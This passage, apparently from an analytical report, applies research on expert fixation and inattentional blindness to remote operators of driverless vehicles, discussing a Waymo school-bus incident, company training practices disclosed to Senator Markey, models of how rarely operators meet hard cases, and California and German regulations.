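Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts—Reality or myth?*, asked 34 strong chess players to find the shortest way to win from a given position. The players could win with a famous five-move sequence that children learn or with a less familiar three-move sequence. Those who missed the shorter win then saw the same position with one bishop moved so that the famous sequence no longer worked. The researchers also showed both solutions to 12 other experts and asked them how many players of each level would find the shorter one.

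| Players | Found the shorter win when the famous one also worked | Experts' prediction | Found it when the famous one no longer worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grandmasters | 100% | Not reported | Not tested |
| 6 international masters | 50% | 86% | 100% |
| 11 masters | 18% | 74% | 100% |
| 11 candidate masters | 0% | 59% | 100% |

Every player noticed the famous sequence first, then looked for a shorter win, typically for 7 to 10 seconds. Players who found the shorter win did not search longer than those who missed it, so lack of effort doesn't explain the failures.

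In *Why good thoughts block better ones* (2008), the same researchers tracked the eye movements of candidate masters working on these positions. The players said they were searching for a better solution, but they looked mostly at the squares that mattered for the one they already had, which may explain why they missed the better one. An operator who sincerely reports having checked for other explanations may likewise have looked mostly at information relevant to the first.

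Bilalić and colleagues estimate that the famous solution reduced strong players to the level of players about three standard deviations weaker. This estimate is rough. Three of six international masters succeeded, compared with five of eight weaker players who saw only the second position. For candidate masters, the estimate is based on two groups in which nobody succeeded, so the comparison can't show how large the gap was.

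The best players, six grandmasters, all seem to have resisted the effect. With so few players, however, a perfect score is compatible with a true success rate as low as 54%, and the study's statistical model estimates a rate of 64% for an average grandmaster. These players were also more than five standard deviations above the average club player, so a company can't expect its senior operators to have the same protection. The experts' predictions suggest that its managers will underestimate the problem.

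Beginners are vulnerable to fixation too, because a few repeated successes are enough to cause it. In Abraham Luchins's 1942 water-jug experiments, which began this line of research, people solved five problems by the same method. Later, 64% of them failed a simple problem that needed a different method, compared with 5% of people without the earlier practice. Similarly, an operator who has just freed five robots from wet leaves may wrongly assume the sixth has the same problem, however long they have been in the job.

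Unlike the assistant at the delivery van, the chess players had not misread the situation. They missed a better answer, but the famous sequence still won the game. When it stopped working, they could see this by imagining the moves, and all of them found the alternative. The old idea still slowed them down. Experts who had already met the first position took 78 seconds on average to solve the second, while a comparable group who saw only the second took 37. The assistant gets no sign that the familiar reading has failed until the taxi has pulled out.

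### Gorillas in scans and fingerprints

Experts can also miss something because they have learned to look for something else in that task. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search chest scans for nodules, small growths that may be cancer. In the last scan, the researchers inserted a picture of a gorilla 48 times the size of an average nodule. Twenty of the 24 radiologists did not report it. According to the review *Error and discrepancy in radiology*, the radiologists spent an average of 5.8 seconds on the images that contained the gorilla, and 12 of the 20 who missed it had looked straight at it.

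Unlike the chess players, who looked in the wrong place, these radiologists looked in the right place but did not register what was there. Eye tracking would therefore not identify an operator who looked at the pedestrians by the van and dismissed them.

A gorilla in a lung scan has no medical significance, so missing it isn't a medical error. *Inattentional blindness in medicine* reviewed five radiology studies of this kind, some of which used unexpected findings that were medically important, such as a large breast mass. It also notes that radiologists who have found one abnormality may be less likely to notice another. Similarly, a robot operator who has spotted a dropped wheel may stop searching before noticing that the rear camera has frozen.

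Expertise helped the radiologists only a little, but none of the untrained people who took the same test saw the gorilla. Skilled basketball players are also more likely than beginners to notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through a game. One explanation is that experts find the main task easier and have attention to spare.

However, the advantage can reverse. Robson and Tangen (2023), in *The invisible 800-pound gorilla*, asked 40 professional fingerprint analysts and 40 novices to decide whether pairs of prints matched. One print in the last pair contained a gorilla. Half of each group was shown a small gorilla near the edge, and the other half was shown one that covered most of the print and looked like ridges thickened by pressure.

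| | Analysts | Novices |
|---|---|---|
| Noticed the small gorilla | 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Noticed the large gorilla | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Correct matching decisions, all six pairs | 93% | 69% |
| Average time on the last pair | 108 s | 55 s |

The difference for the large gorilla has a 95% confidence interval of about 7 to 57 percentage points. It was significant only when the researchers also counted people who mentioned the gorilla after follow-up questions. The analysts were also about 21 years older on average, which can increase this kind of blindness, but age should have had the same effect with the small gorilla. Robson and Tangen plausibly suggest that analysts learn to ignore finger pressure because it varies from print to print and doesn't help identify a person. The gorilla was made of that kind of detail, so analysts would tend to overlook it.

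More expertise therefore seems to help when experts have learned to use the sign that contradicts their reading of the situation, but to hurt when that sign resembles something they have learned to ignore. Robot operators have to ignore a lot, such as shadows on the pavement. An experienced operator will dismiss these faster than a recruit, but is also more likely to dismiss an open cellar hatch that looks like a shadow. A company could ask its best operators what they routinely ignore, then build test scenes in which one of those things matters.

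### A school bus in Austin

A remote assistant's wrong answer contributed to a traffic violation in Texas on 12 January 2026. According to *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin at about 7:55 a.m. to pick up children, with red lights flashing and both stop arms out. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

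Three cars then went past the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, this time on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed, but nobody was hit.

Misrecognition could explain the agent's answer. Four cars had passed the bus before the agent replied, and traffic flowing past a bus usually means that it isn't loading. An agent who relied mainly on this cue might have taken the scene for a familiar one, a parked bus, and not checked for other cues. The cue is less reliable in Austin than it seems. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo’s Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) cites local reports of thousands of stop-arm violations there that school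 year, mostly by human drivers.

But nobody outside the investigation knows why the agent said no. The NTSB has not reported how experienced the agent was, what was on the screen, or how long the agent looked at it. The other cars may have been out of view. The picture may have been late or too coarse to show the lights, or the agent may have pressed the wrong button. The question also combined two things, so "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, that its signals were off, or that the agent couldn't see any signals. An inexperienced agent could have made any of these mistakes, so the case is not evidence that expertise causes them.

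Some reports claim more than the investigators do. School Bus Fleet's headline attributes the incident to human error, although the NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause. Shepardson (2026), in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, writes that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but the NTSB describes only the order of events.

Some Waymo cars passed school buses without a person's advice. In December 2025, Waymo recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Its filing with the road safety agency NHTSA, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), explains that cars that had stopped for a bus sometimes calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo had updated all the cars by 17 November, but the violations continued. Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports that the NTSB has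 added an incident on 25 March to its investigation. On 9 November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after the update. None of these reports gives the number of later cases that involved a remote assistant.

Investigators could narrow down the explanations by interviewing the agent before replaying the recording, then showing the same feed to other agents. If most of them also answered "No", the likely cause would be the picture or the question. If they answered "No" only when the passing cars were visible, the traffic probably misled them.

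### Countermeasures and what they cost

Telling operators to look again is unlikely to be enough. The researchers told the chess players to find the shortest win, and all of them kept looking after they saw the famous sequence, but no candidate master benefited. A useful check has to direct operators' attention somewhere their first idea does not. The table shows how four such checks might work at the school bus. The times are estimates, because none of the studies described here timed these checks on remote operators.

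| Check | At the school bus | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| Name what should be visible if the reading is right | "If it isn't loading, the arm is folded, the lights are dark and the door is shut" | About 3 s |
| Ask for the strongest contrary sign | "What most suggests that children are getting on?" | About 5 s |
| Word the question neutrally | "Is the stop arm out, folded or not visible?" | None, or 2 s for a second question |
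| Use a second reader | A colleague answers separately | 2 s if both start together, 10 s or more if not |

Operators can check their reading of a situation by naming what should be visible if it is correct. The evidence for this check is indirect but encouraging. Strong chess players found the better solution once the familiar one had visibly failed, and a prediction can expose a wrong reading before the vehicle moves. The fire commander who expected the smoke to turn white used the same method. The signs have to differ between the two readings, since a parked school bus and a loading one are both yellow and stationary. Operators also have to see each sign for themselves, because a stop arm they haven't seen may still be extended.

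**Asking for the strongest contrary sign.** Some of Robson and Tangen's participants mentioned the gorilla only when the researchers asked whether the last trial had seemed different or unusual, and they could then describe it accurately. Asking operators for the strongest sign against their assessment can therefore bring out something they have seen but not reported. It can't help those who never registered the sign, and most of the analysts did not see the large gorilla even after questioning. Operators may also start giving a stock answer if asked at every request. Boredom is a bigger obstacle than time, since 40 requests per shift at five seconds each would add up to 3 minutes and 20 seconds. It makes sense to keep the question for advice that could put someone in danger.

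Leading questions can bias people towards the suggested answer. The question in Austin suggested "yes", but the agent said "No", so its ambiguity was probably the greater fault. Asking separately about the type of vehicle, the lights and the stop arm would make each answer clear, and an answer of "can't tell" should keep the car where it is. There is also some reason to withhold the software's guess until operators have looked. Bilalić and colleagues cite experiments in which people who were given the names of some American states recalled fewer of the rest, so information supplied with a question can narrow what comes to mind. Those experiments tested memory, and a company would have to test whether the effect holds for street scenes.

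A second reader helps only if the two readers make different mistakes. If each radiologist had an 83% chance of missing the gorilla, independently of the other, both would miss it 69% of the time. On the same assumption, two fingerprint analysts would both miss the large gorilla 81% of the time, but an analyst and a novice would both miss it only about 50% of the time. A newcomer may therefore be better than another veteran at noticing what doesn't fit. The newcomer's view of what it means should carry less weight, though, because novices were much worse at matching the prints.

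Operators who see the same poor picture and answer the same question will often be wrong together. If each wrongly clears a loading bus with probability p, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the chance that both do so is

p² + ρp(1 − p).

If each reader has a 2% chance of error (p), the chance that both are wrong is 0.04% if their errors are independent, but 0.63% if the correlation between their errors (ρ) is 0.3. At that correlation, the second reader would prevent about two thirds of the errors instead of nearly all of them. To keep the correlation low, the readers should not see each other's answers, and could start with different cameras.

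Requiring both readers to agree before the car moves also causes more needless waiting. If each reader wrongly holds the car 5% of the time when a bus isn't loading, at least one of them will do so 8–10% of the time. The extra waiting is acceptable at a school bus, but it could be unacceptable when a delivery robot is blocking a narrow pavement.

The delay depends on when the second reader starts. Suppose that answer times follow a bell curve with a mean of 10 seconds and a standard deviation of 4. If two people open the feed together and work independently, the slower one takes 12.3 seconds on average. If the second reader starts only after the first has answered, the average total is 20 seconds plus the time needed to find someone free. A remote driver with four seconds to avoid a hazard can't use a second reader and has time to check at most one expected sign. A vehicle that slows down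 early enough to give the driver more time is better protection for that job.

### Testing the checks

A company could test these measures on pairs of clips that share a strong cue but need different answers, such as traffic flowing past a parked bus and traffic flowing past a bus that is loading. It would randomly assign operators to a check, then record wrong clearances, wrong holds and answer times. Counting wrong holds would show whether a check merely made operators say "wait" more often.

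In part of the test, loading buses should appear about as often as they do at work, because operators who expect one in every other clip will look harder than they do on an ordinary morning. The company should also test newcomers to see whether experience raises or lowers the error rate for each kind of misleading sign.

Rare errors need many clips. If operators make no mistakes in n independent clips, the highest error rate still compatible with that result, at 95% confidence, is roughly

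3/n.

An operator who makes no errors on 30 loading buses could still wrongly clear one in ten. Showing that the error rate is below 1% takes about 300 clips without an error. The clips need to come from many streets, because 300 views of one bus would mostly test whether operators remember it.

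## Whether remote operators get enough varied practice

Operators keep a skill only if they continue to use it, and the requests they receive from vehicles determine which skills they practise. As the software improves, an operator may work for years without encountering some of the situations that matter most. Companies publish little about how much varied practice their operators get. The fullest account is in the letters that Aurora and six other American companies sent to Senator Edward Markey in February and March 2026.

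### How companies train their operators

Six of the companies described their training in some detail. Nuro said only that it has structured qualification programmes and monitors performance.

| Company | Before live work | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | Performance measures, investigation of errors |
| May Mobility | A bootcamp of several days, simulations, then supervised work off and on public roads | Managers watch live shifts; simulations of poorly handled sessions |
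| Motional | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Regular training, including on new situations |
| Tesla | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases | Random audits, with coaching for anyone who shows a gap in knowledge |
| Waymo | Lectures, shadowing, simulations that replay real events, a test for each type of request | Monthly coaching, recertification every six months |
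| Zoox | Training that follows California's rules and SAE's recommendations | Audits; more training when the tools or service area change |

Only Motional gave the total length of its training, which was 60 days. Those days could include many different scenes or the same few repeated.

Waymo's system sends a request only to an agent certified for that type of request. An agent who makes a mistake loses the certification at once and needs remedial training before returning to live work. These rules should ensure that agents know how to use each tool, but one type of request can cover very different situations. An agent might have to suggest a path round a delivery van one day and a fallen power line the next, and could pass the test without having seen anything like the power line.

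May Mobility's method comes closest to giving operators varied practice. Its staff search a database for sessions that an operator could have handled better, then simulate the event and counsel the operator individually. If the company gives the simulation to everyone, the whole team can learn from one person's mistake. A course built from these simulations should also include similar scenes in which the obvious answer was right.

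### The senator's criticisms and the companies' answers

Senator Edward J. Markey's office accused the seven companies of "a stunning lack of transparency" after reading the letters. None disclosed how often its vehicles need help. The office also criticised Waymo for using agents in the Philippines who don't hold American driving licences, and objected that, with no federal standard, each company sets its own limit for delays. According to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*, Markey has asked NHTSA to investigate and is working on legislation.

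The companies wrote their letters in response to Markey's original questions, before he published these criticisms. Waymo argued that the number of requests is a poor measure of how well its cars drive, since the cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before an agent answers. May Mobility said its rate keeps changing and companies don't measure it in a standard way, so the numbers could be misleading. Several companies also said that disclosing operational details would help competitors or create security risks.

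Waymo said its Philippine agents hold local licences, have clean driving records, study local road rules and leave the most complex tasks to staff in the United States. It also argued that distance matters less than the network, because its two American centres are over 1,000 miles apart but have the same delay. Markey's office pointed out that the typical delay is still longer from the Philippines, at 250 milliseconds compared with 150 from the American centres.

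May Mobility's objection is a better reason to publish the numbers with definitions than to withhold them. But a total would not show whether operators get enough practice. To judge that, a regulator would need to know how often each operator encounters each kind of situation, which Markey did not ask.

Licences also matter for practice, because operators learn about roads when they drive off duty. An agent who drives to work in Michigan passes American roadworks and school buses that a colleague in the Philippines does not see. But the agent who gave the wrong answer about the school bus in Austin was working in Michigan, so this exposure does not guarantee good judgement.

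Staff numbers don't show how often Waymo's cars need help either. Waymo has about 70 agents on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars. That is 70 × 168 = 11,760 agent-hours a week, in which the cars make about 400,000 trips, or 34 per agent-hour. If every trip needed one answer, an agent would have almost two minutes for each, and Waymo says a typical interaction lasts only seconds. Seventy agents could therefore handle anything from a few requests a day to more than one per trip.

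### What better software leaves to practise on

Motional gave the only figures on how the mix of requests has changed. In 2022, about 90% of its remote interactions were about unusual static obstacles. The share is now about 6%, because its cars have become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

These are shares of an undisclosed total, so they can't show whether operators now meet more of the other situations. Suppose that the cars made 1,000 requests over some distance in 2022, 900 about static obstacles and 100 about something else. If there are still 100 other requests over the same distance, they now make up 94% of about 106 requests, and the total has fallen by almost nine tenths. If the total is still 1,000, the other requests have risen from 100 to 940. Both explanations fit the figures, but the first seems more likely for software that is improving.

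What matters for practice is how many cases each operator gets. If a type of case needs a person e times per mile, the fleet drives M miles a year, and N operators share the requests equally, each operator meets it

λ = eM/N

times a year. Better software reduces e. But it also lets a company run more cars with the same staff, which increases M/N. If the software halves the rate of a rare case and each operator covers twice as many miles, λ stays the same. Waymo expects its staffing to follow the falling rate of requests, so its operators may meet hard cases as often as before, with fewer easy ones in between.

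According to Waymo's figures, its cars drive about 4 million miles a week, or 340 miles for each hour an agent is on duty. An agent on duty for 1,600 hours a year covers about 540,000 miles. If a situation requires an agent's help once every million miles, and requests go to agents at random, each agent will see it about once every two years, although it will occur in the fleet four times a week. The company can therefore gain plenty of experience with a situation that most of its agents have never seen.

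Recruits use easy cases to get used to the display and to learn what an ordinary street looks like through the cameras. Without those cases, a recruit's first live request may be a confusing emergency scene, which means learning the tools and understanding the scene at the same time. Experience also goes out of date. Someone who joined Motional in 2022 may have become very good at static obstacles, which are now a small part of the work.

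Operators' own answers may speed up this change. Motional says it can train its software on path plans that people have reviewed, so that the cars need less help. Each good answer may then make operators less likely to practise the same case again.

Working hours also affect what each operator sees. May Mobility's operators work in the daytime, with the last shift ending at 6 p.m. Aurora assigns its specialists to 12-hour day or night shifts. One of Waymo's example shifts runs from 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. An agent who always works that shift will see few school buses, and a daytime agent will see few crowds leaving bars. Rotating people between shifts would give each of them a more varied mix, but changing shifts can also make them tired.

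Waymo's agents answer requests from a common pool, so they may see streets in several cities. This gives them variety but less knowledge of each city, and remote drivers consider local knowledge essential. A pool probably works better for short questions about what an object is than for planning a route through a complicated junction.

### Whether agents find out how their advice turned out

Operators learn little from varied practice if they don't find out which of their answers were right, and none of the seven companies told Markey that it routinely gives operators this information. They give feedback on selected sessions instead. Waymo's monthly coaching, for example, covers a sample of events. Tesla takes operators off duty for coaching if a random audit reveals a gap in their knowledge, and Zoox's supervisors give feedback during the shift. Aurora records every session and said it uses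 the recordings to improve its product and policies, but it didn't mention using them to show specialists what happened next.

Waymo's agents answer each request within seconds, and their next request comes from a different car. Unless the system shows them the outcome, they have little chance to learn whether their advice worked or made no difference.

Random samples cover rare cases especially poorly. If reviewers check one request in 50, and an operator meets a situation once every two years, the operator can expect feedback on it about once every 100 years. The company could review every rare case and sample only the common ones. It would need to select the rare cases by what was in the scene rather than by how they ended, because otherwise reviewers would miss wrong answers that did no harm.

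Waymo judges agents partly on handling time, and Motional measures the time it takes to resolve a request. These metrics make sense for common questions, but companies could exclude rare cases so that operators have no reason to rush an unfamiliar scene.

### Pouring the same coffee all day

Some people who control humanoid robots and robot arms get even less variety, because their job is to produce data for training the robots' software. *How to train your robot, over and over* (Christopher, 2026, first published online in the Los Angeles Times) describes a "senior robotic pilot" at Encord, a San Francisco start-up, who can spend eight hours a day moving controllers to make robot arms pour the same cup of coffee. After each attempt, he tips the coffee back into the pot and starts again.

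He still often spills the coffee, and when he does, he deletes the record because the customers want data without mistakes. But a remote operator who will have to rescue a robot that has knocked over a mug learns most from failed attempts, especially if they carry on and correct the mistake.

The job isn't always so repetitive. Encord's workers may open fridges, whisk liquids or sort cutlery, depending on the day, and the coffee pourer later moved the dish rack and plates around the machine so that the robots would learn to cope with different kitchens. This may also have helped him control the arms in different positions, but he had arranged each scene himself, so he didn't need to work out the layout before he started.

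The two kinds of work may soon overlap. In the same report, Encord's co-founder Ulrik Hansen says the company plans a teleoperation centre, because robots will need "exception handling when they get things wrong". Data collectors are obvious recruits because they already know the controls. Their hours of pouring should help them control the arms, but should do little to help them understand an unfamiliar scene. To prepare them, a company could have them take over from robots that have already failed, and keep the recordings of their mistakes for training people.

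Hansen also expects hundreds of teleoperators to learn where the system fails, after which the company can move the work to cheaper places abroad or in the Midwest. Unless the same people move with it, the new centre will start with operators who have never encountered these failures. The company may easily pass on its written procedures to them, but it won't be able to pass on the knowledge that experts can't put into words.

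### The chance of never meeting a case

A simple calculation shows how the frequency of a case and the length of an operator's career combine. If an operator meets a type of case λ times a year on average and stays T years, the expected number is λT. If cases arrive independently and at a steady rate, the chance of never meeting one is

exp(−λT).

If a case comes up once every two years on average (λ = 0.5), an operator who stays one year has a 61% chance of never meeting it, while one who stays four years has a 14% chance.

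For safety, it matters more how often a case reaches someone who has never handled one. Each operator who meets the case at all has exactly one first time, so the share of cases that reach a first-timer is the expected number of first times divided by the expected number of cases, or

(1 − exp(−λT))/(λT).

Operators who have never had one of these cases before will handle 79% of them when λT = 0.5, and 43% even if everyone stays four years (λT = 2).

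The table uses invented numbers to compare ways of improving these odds. In the rows with a specialist team, a tenth of the operators handle every case of this type, so each of them sees ten times as many. The last row adds simulated cases at random times, averaging 1.5 per operator per year.

| Arrangement | Cases per operator per year | Years in the job | Operators who never meet one | Live cases that reach a first-timer |
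|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone shares the cases | 0.5 | 1 | 61% | 79% |
| Everyone shares, longer tenure | 0.5 | 4 | 14% | 43% |
| Specialist team | 5 | 1 | 1% of the team | 20% |
| Specialist team, longer tenure | 5 | 4 | Almost none of the team | 5% |
| Everyone shares, with simulation | 2 (0.5 live) | 1 | 14% | 43% |

**Specialist teams** improve the odds most in this example. Waymo's Event Response Team is made up of its most senior agents, all working in the United States. They respond to collisions, deal with the police and passengers, and arrange towing. But ordinary agents then get none of this practice, and they still have to recognise when a case belongs to the specialists. A dangerous scene may reach them as a routine question, as the school bus in Austin did. The team also has to work round the clock. At 1,600 hours a year per person, keeping one seat filled takes between five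 and six people, so a small company may not be able to have specialists.

Simulation can do better than the table suggests, because a company can choose which situations its operators train on. If every recruit handles a simulated version of each known situation before starting live work, no operator will face one with no experience of it. Recordings from the fleet can supply the examples. An operator who meets a situation once every two years would need 32 years to see 16 examples, but a fleet that meets it four times a week records 16 in a month. At two minutes per clip, those 16 would take about half an hour. At the same rate, fifty rare situations would take about 27 hours, which is less than four ordinary shifts.

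A recorded case is not fully equivalent to a real one, because the operator knows it is an exercise and the recording can't show what would have happened after different advice. Recordings also can't provide practice for situations the fleet has never met. Simulation is probably most useful for learning to recognise the signs of a situation, and less useful for learning how people on the street react to what the vehicle does next.

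The formula's steady rate is also optimistic, because many rare cases come in clusters. A flood or a street festival may produce four similar requests in one evening. Suppose an operator meets a type of case twice a year on average, but always in groups of four. A group then comes only once every two years on average, so the chance of meeting none in a year is 61%, not the 14% that the formula gives. The four cases in a group will also resemble one another, so the operator learns less from them than from four cases on different streets. A company should therefore count separate occasions rather than requests.

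### How long operators stay

None of the seven letters gives figures on how long operators stay, how many leave each year or what they earn, and Markey did not ask for them. The four years in the table are therefore only an example. Aurora mentioned that its specialists can receive bonuses and shares, which may encourage them to stay.

Researchers might estimate how long remote operators stay in the job from figures for contact-centre staff or military drone crews, but either figure could be badly wrong. Contact-centre staff also answer a queue of requests in shifts, but they don't need months of training in how a vehicle behaves. Drone crews train for a long time and do similar work at a screen, but the armed forces decide how long they serve in a post. A company can instead use its payroll records, which show how long its own operators have stayed.

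Average tenure can give too favourable a picture. If operators are equally likely to leave at any time, some stay for years and many leave within months. The chance of never meeting a case is then

1/(1 + λT),

where T is the average stay. For λ = 0.5 and an average of four years, this is 33%, compared with 14% if everyone stays exactly four years. In a stable workforce of this kind, a company that loses a quarter of its operators each year has an average stay of about four years, and one that loses all of them in a typical year has an average of one.

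Keeping operators longer costs money, and the calculation helps show when it is worthwhile. If an operator meets a case 50 times a year, almost everyone will have seen several within the first few months, so longer tenure adds little variety. An operator who stays four years still has a 67% chance of never meeting a case that comes once every ten years, so simulation is a better use of the money there. Longer tenure makes the most difference for cases that come roughly once every year or two. Experienced operators are valuable for other reasons too, but only if they have kept learning.

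### What fades between rare cases

An operator who has handled a rare case may forget how to do it before the next one comes. The benefits of hazard perception courses for new drivers faded at very different rates, and those drivers were also practising on the road after the course. An operator who handles only routine requests gets no such practice at rare ones.

Suppose that what an operator gained from practising a rare case halves with every six months without practice, and that each new case restores the skill completely. The six-month figure is invented, and real skills may fade quickly at first and then more slowly. The table shows how much of the gain would be left, on average, when the next live case arrives.

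| Practice | Average share left | Share left at the end of the longest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Live cases only, once every two years on average | 27% | Close to none |
| Simulation every six months | 72% | 50% |
| Simulation every three months | 85% | 71% |

Going from no scheduled practice to two sessions a year helps much more than going from two to four. Waymo's recertification every six months may therefore be a reasonable compromise, but Waymo gave Markey no evidence for choosing that interval and didn't say whether recertification covers rare situations or mainly common ones. Zoox gives extra training when its tools or service area change, which keeps operators up to date but won't necessarily come when a skill is fading.

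Scheduled practice matters most for tools that companies keep for emergencies. Waymo has one that lets a trained agent move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour. As of February 2026, nobody had used it outside training. Tesla's operators can take direct control of a car, but only as a last resort. An operator who does so has to switch from giving advice to driving through a screen, in an awkward situation and perhaps months after last driving that way. As the software becomes more reliable, these skills will depend increasingly on training.

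A company could measure how much operators forget by randomly assigning them to a refresher after three, six or nine months and testing each of them on new clips just before it begins. Only the first clip of each type should count, because an operator gets no warm-up before a real request. Understanding and control need separate scores here too, because an operator may still recognise at once that a car has stopped in a dangerous place but have forgotten how to start the tool that moves it.

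### What the rules require

California updated its rules on 28 April 2026, according to a hearing paper by the California State Assembly (2026). The earlier rules, in the California Code of Regulations, required companies to maintain a training programme and certify that each remote operator's training was sufficient. The new rules for testing on public roads, the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, allow a company to assign a request only to someone it has trained and certified for that type of request, much as Waymo does.

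Operators must first learn about the driving software, the tools and how to escalate a problem. They then need training and an assessment for each type of request. The company must keep an up-to-date list of who holds which certificates, and send the state its revised course outline within ten business days of any important change. A remote assistant needs only a valid driving licence, while a remote driver also needs a state permit, three years with a licence and a good driving record.

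The rules set no minimum hours for either job. They also don't specify how often a company must renew a certificate or how many different situations an operator must have handled. An operator could therefore remain certified for years without seeing an unusual case. Autonomous Vehicle International reports that some of the new provisions took effect immediately and others will follow in stages.

California's rules will also provide a little data on how often vehicles fail. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* lists immobilisations, in which a driverless vehicle has stopped in a traffic lane and needs someone to retrieve or drive it, among the events that companies have to report. These reports will leave out every case that a remote assistant solved with advice, so they won't show how often vehicles need help,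 which is what Markey asked.

Germany has allowed remote driving on public roads since 1 December 2025, as heise online's *Remote-controlled cars allowed to drive on public roads* reports. Remote drivers must be at least 21, have held the right licence for three years and have completed special training, according to *Germany*, a summary by the law firm Bird & Bird. The vehicle's keeper must employ them directly, not through an outside contractor. This might keep experience within a company, though a direct employee can also leave after a few months. The rules also provide for research into whether the requirements are appropriate and how remote driving affects the drivers. DLR's *Remote Driving* lists this research among the services of DLR, Germany's aerospace research centre.

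In 2023, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, an American industry group within SAE, published a best practice for remote assistance that covers training and how to respond to requests. Aurora says it follows this guidance. Waymo hired the certification company TÜV SÜD to check its programme in 2025. The auditors spent several days at one of Waymo's centres and confirmed that its policies and practices followed the guidance. The audit is better evidence than a company's own assurance, but following the guidance doesn't prove that agents can understand an unfamiliar scene.

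No federal rules covered remote operators when Markey's office published its findings. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the US government was working in July on requirements for how driverless vehicles behave on the road. Such requirements could improve the vehicles without changing the practice their operators get.

A regulator that wanted to check for varied practice could build on California's list of certificates. For each operator and each kind of situation, the company would add the number of live and simulated cases, the date of the last one and the score on the last test. The regulator could then set a maximum gap between cases, such as six months, instead of a minimum number of hours. It would have to define the situations by what is in the scene, because a company could otherwise satisfy the rule with 20 cases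 involving nearly identical vans. It should also inspect some of the recordings, since an operator can be recorded as completing an exercise without looking at it properly.
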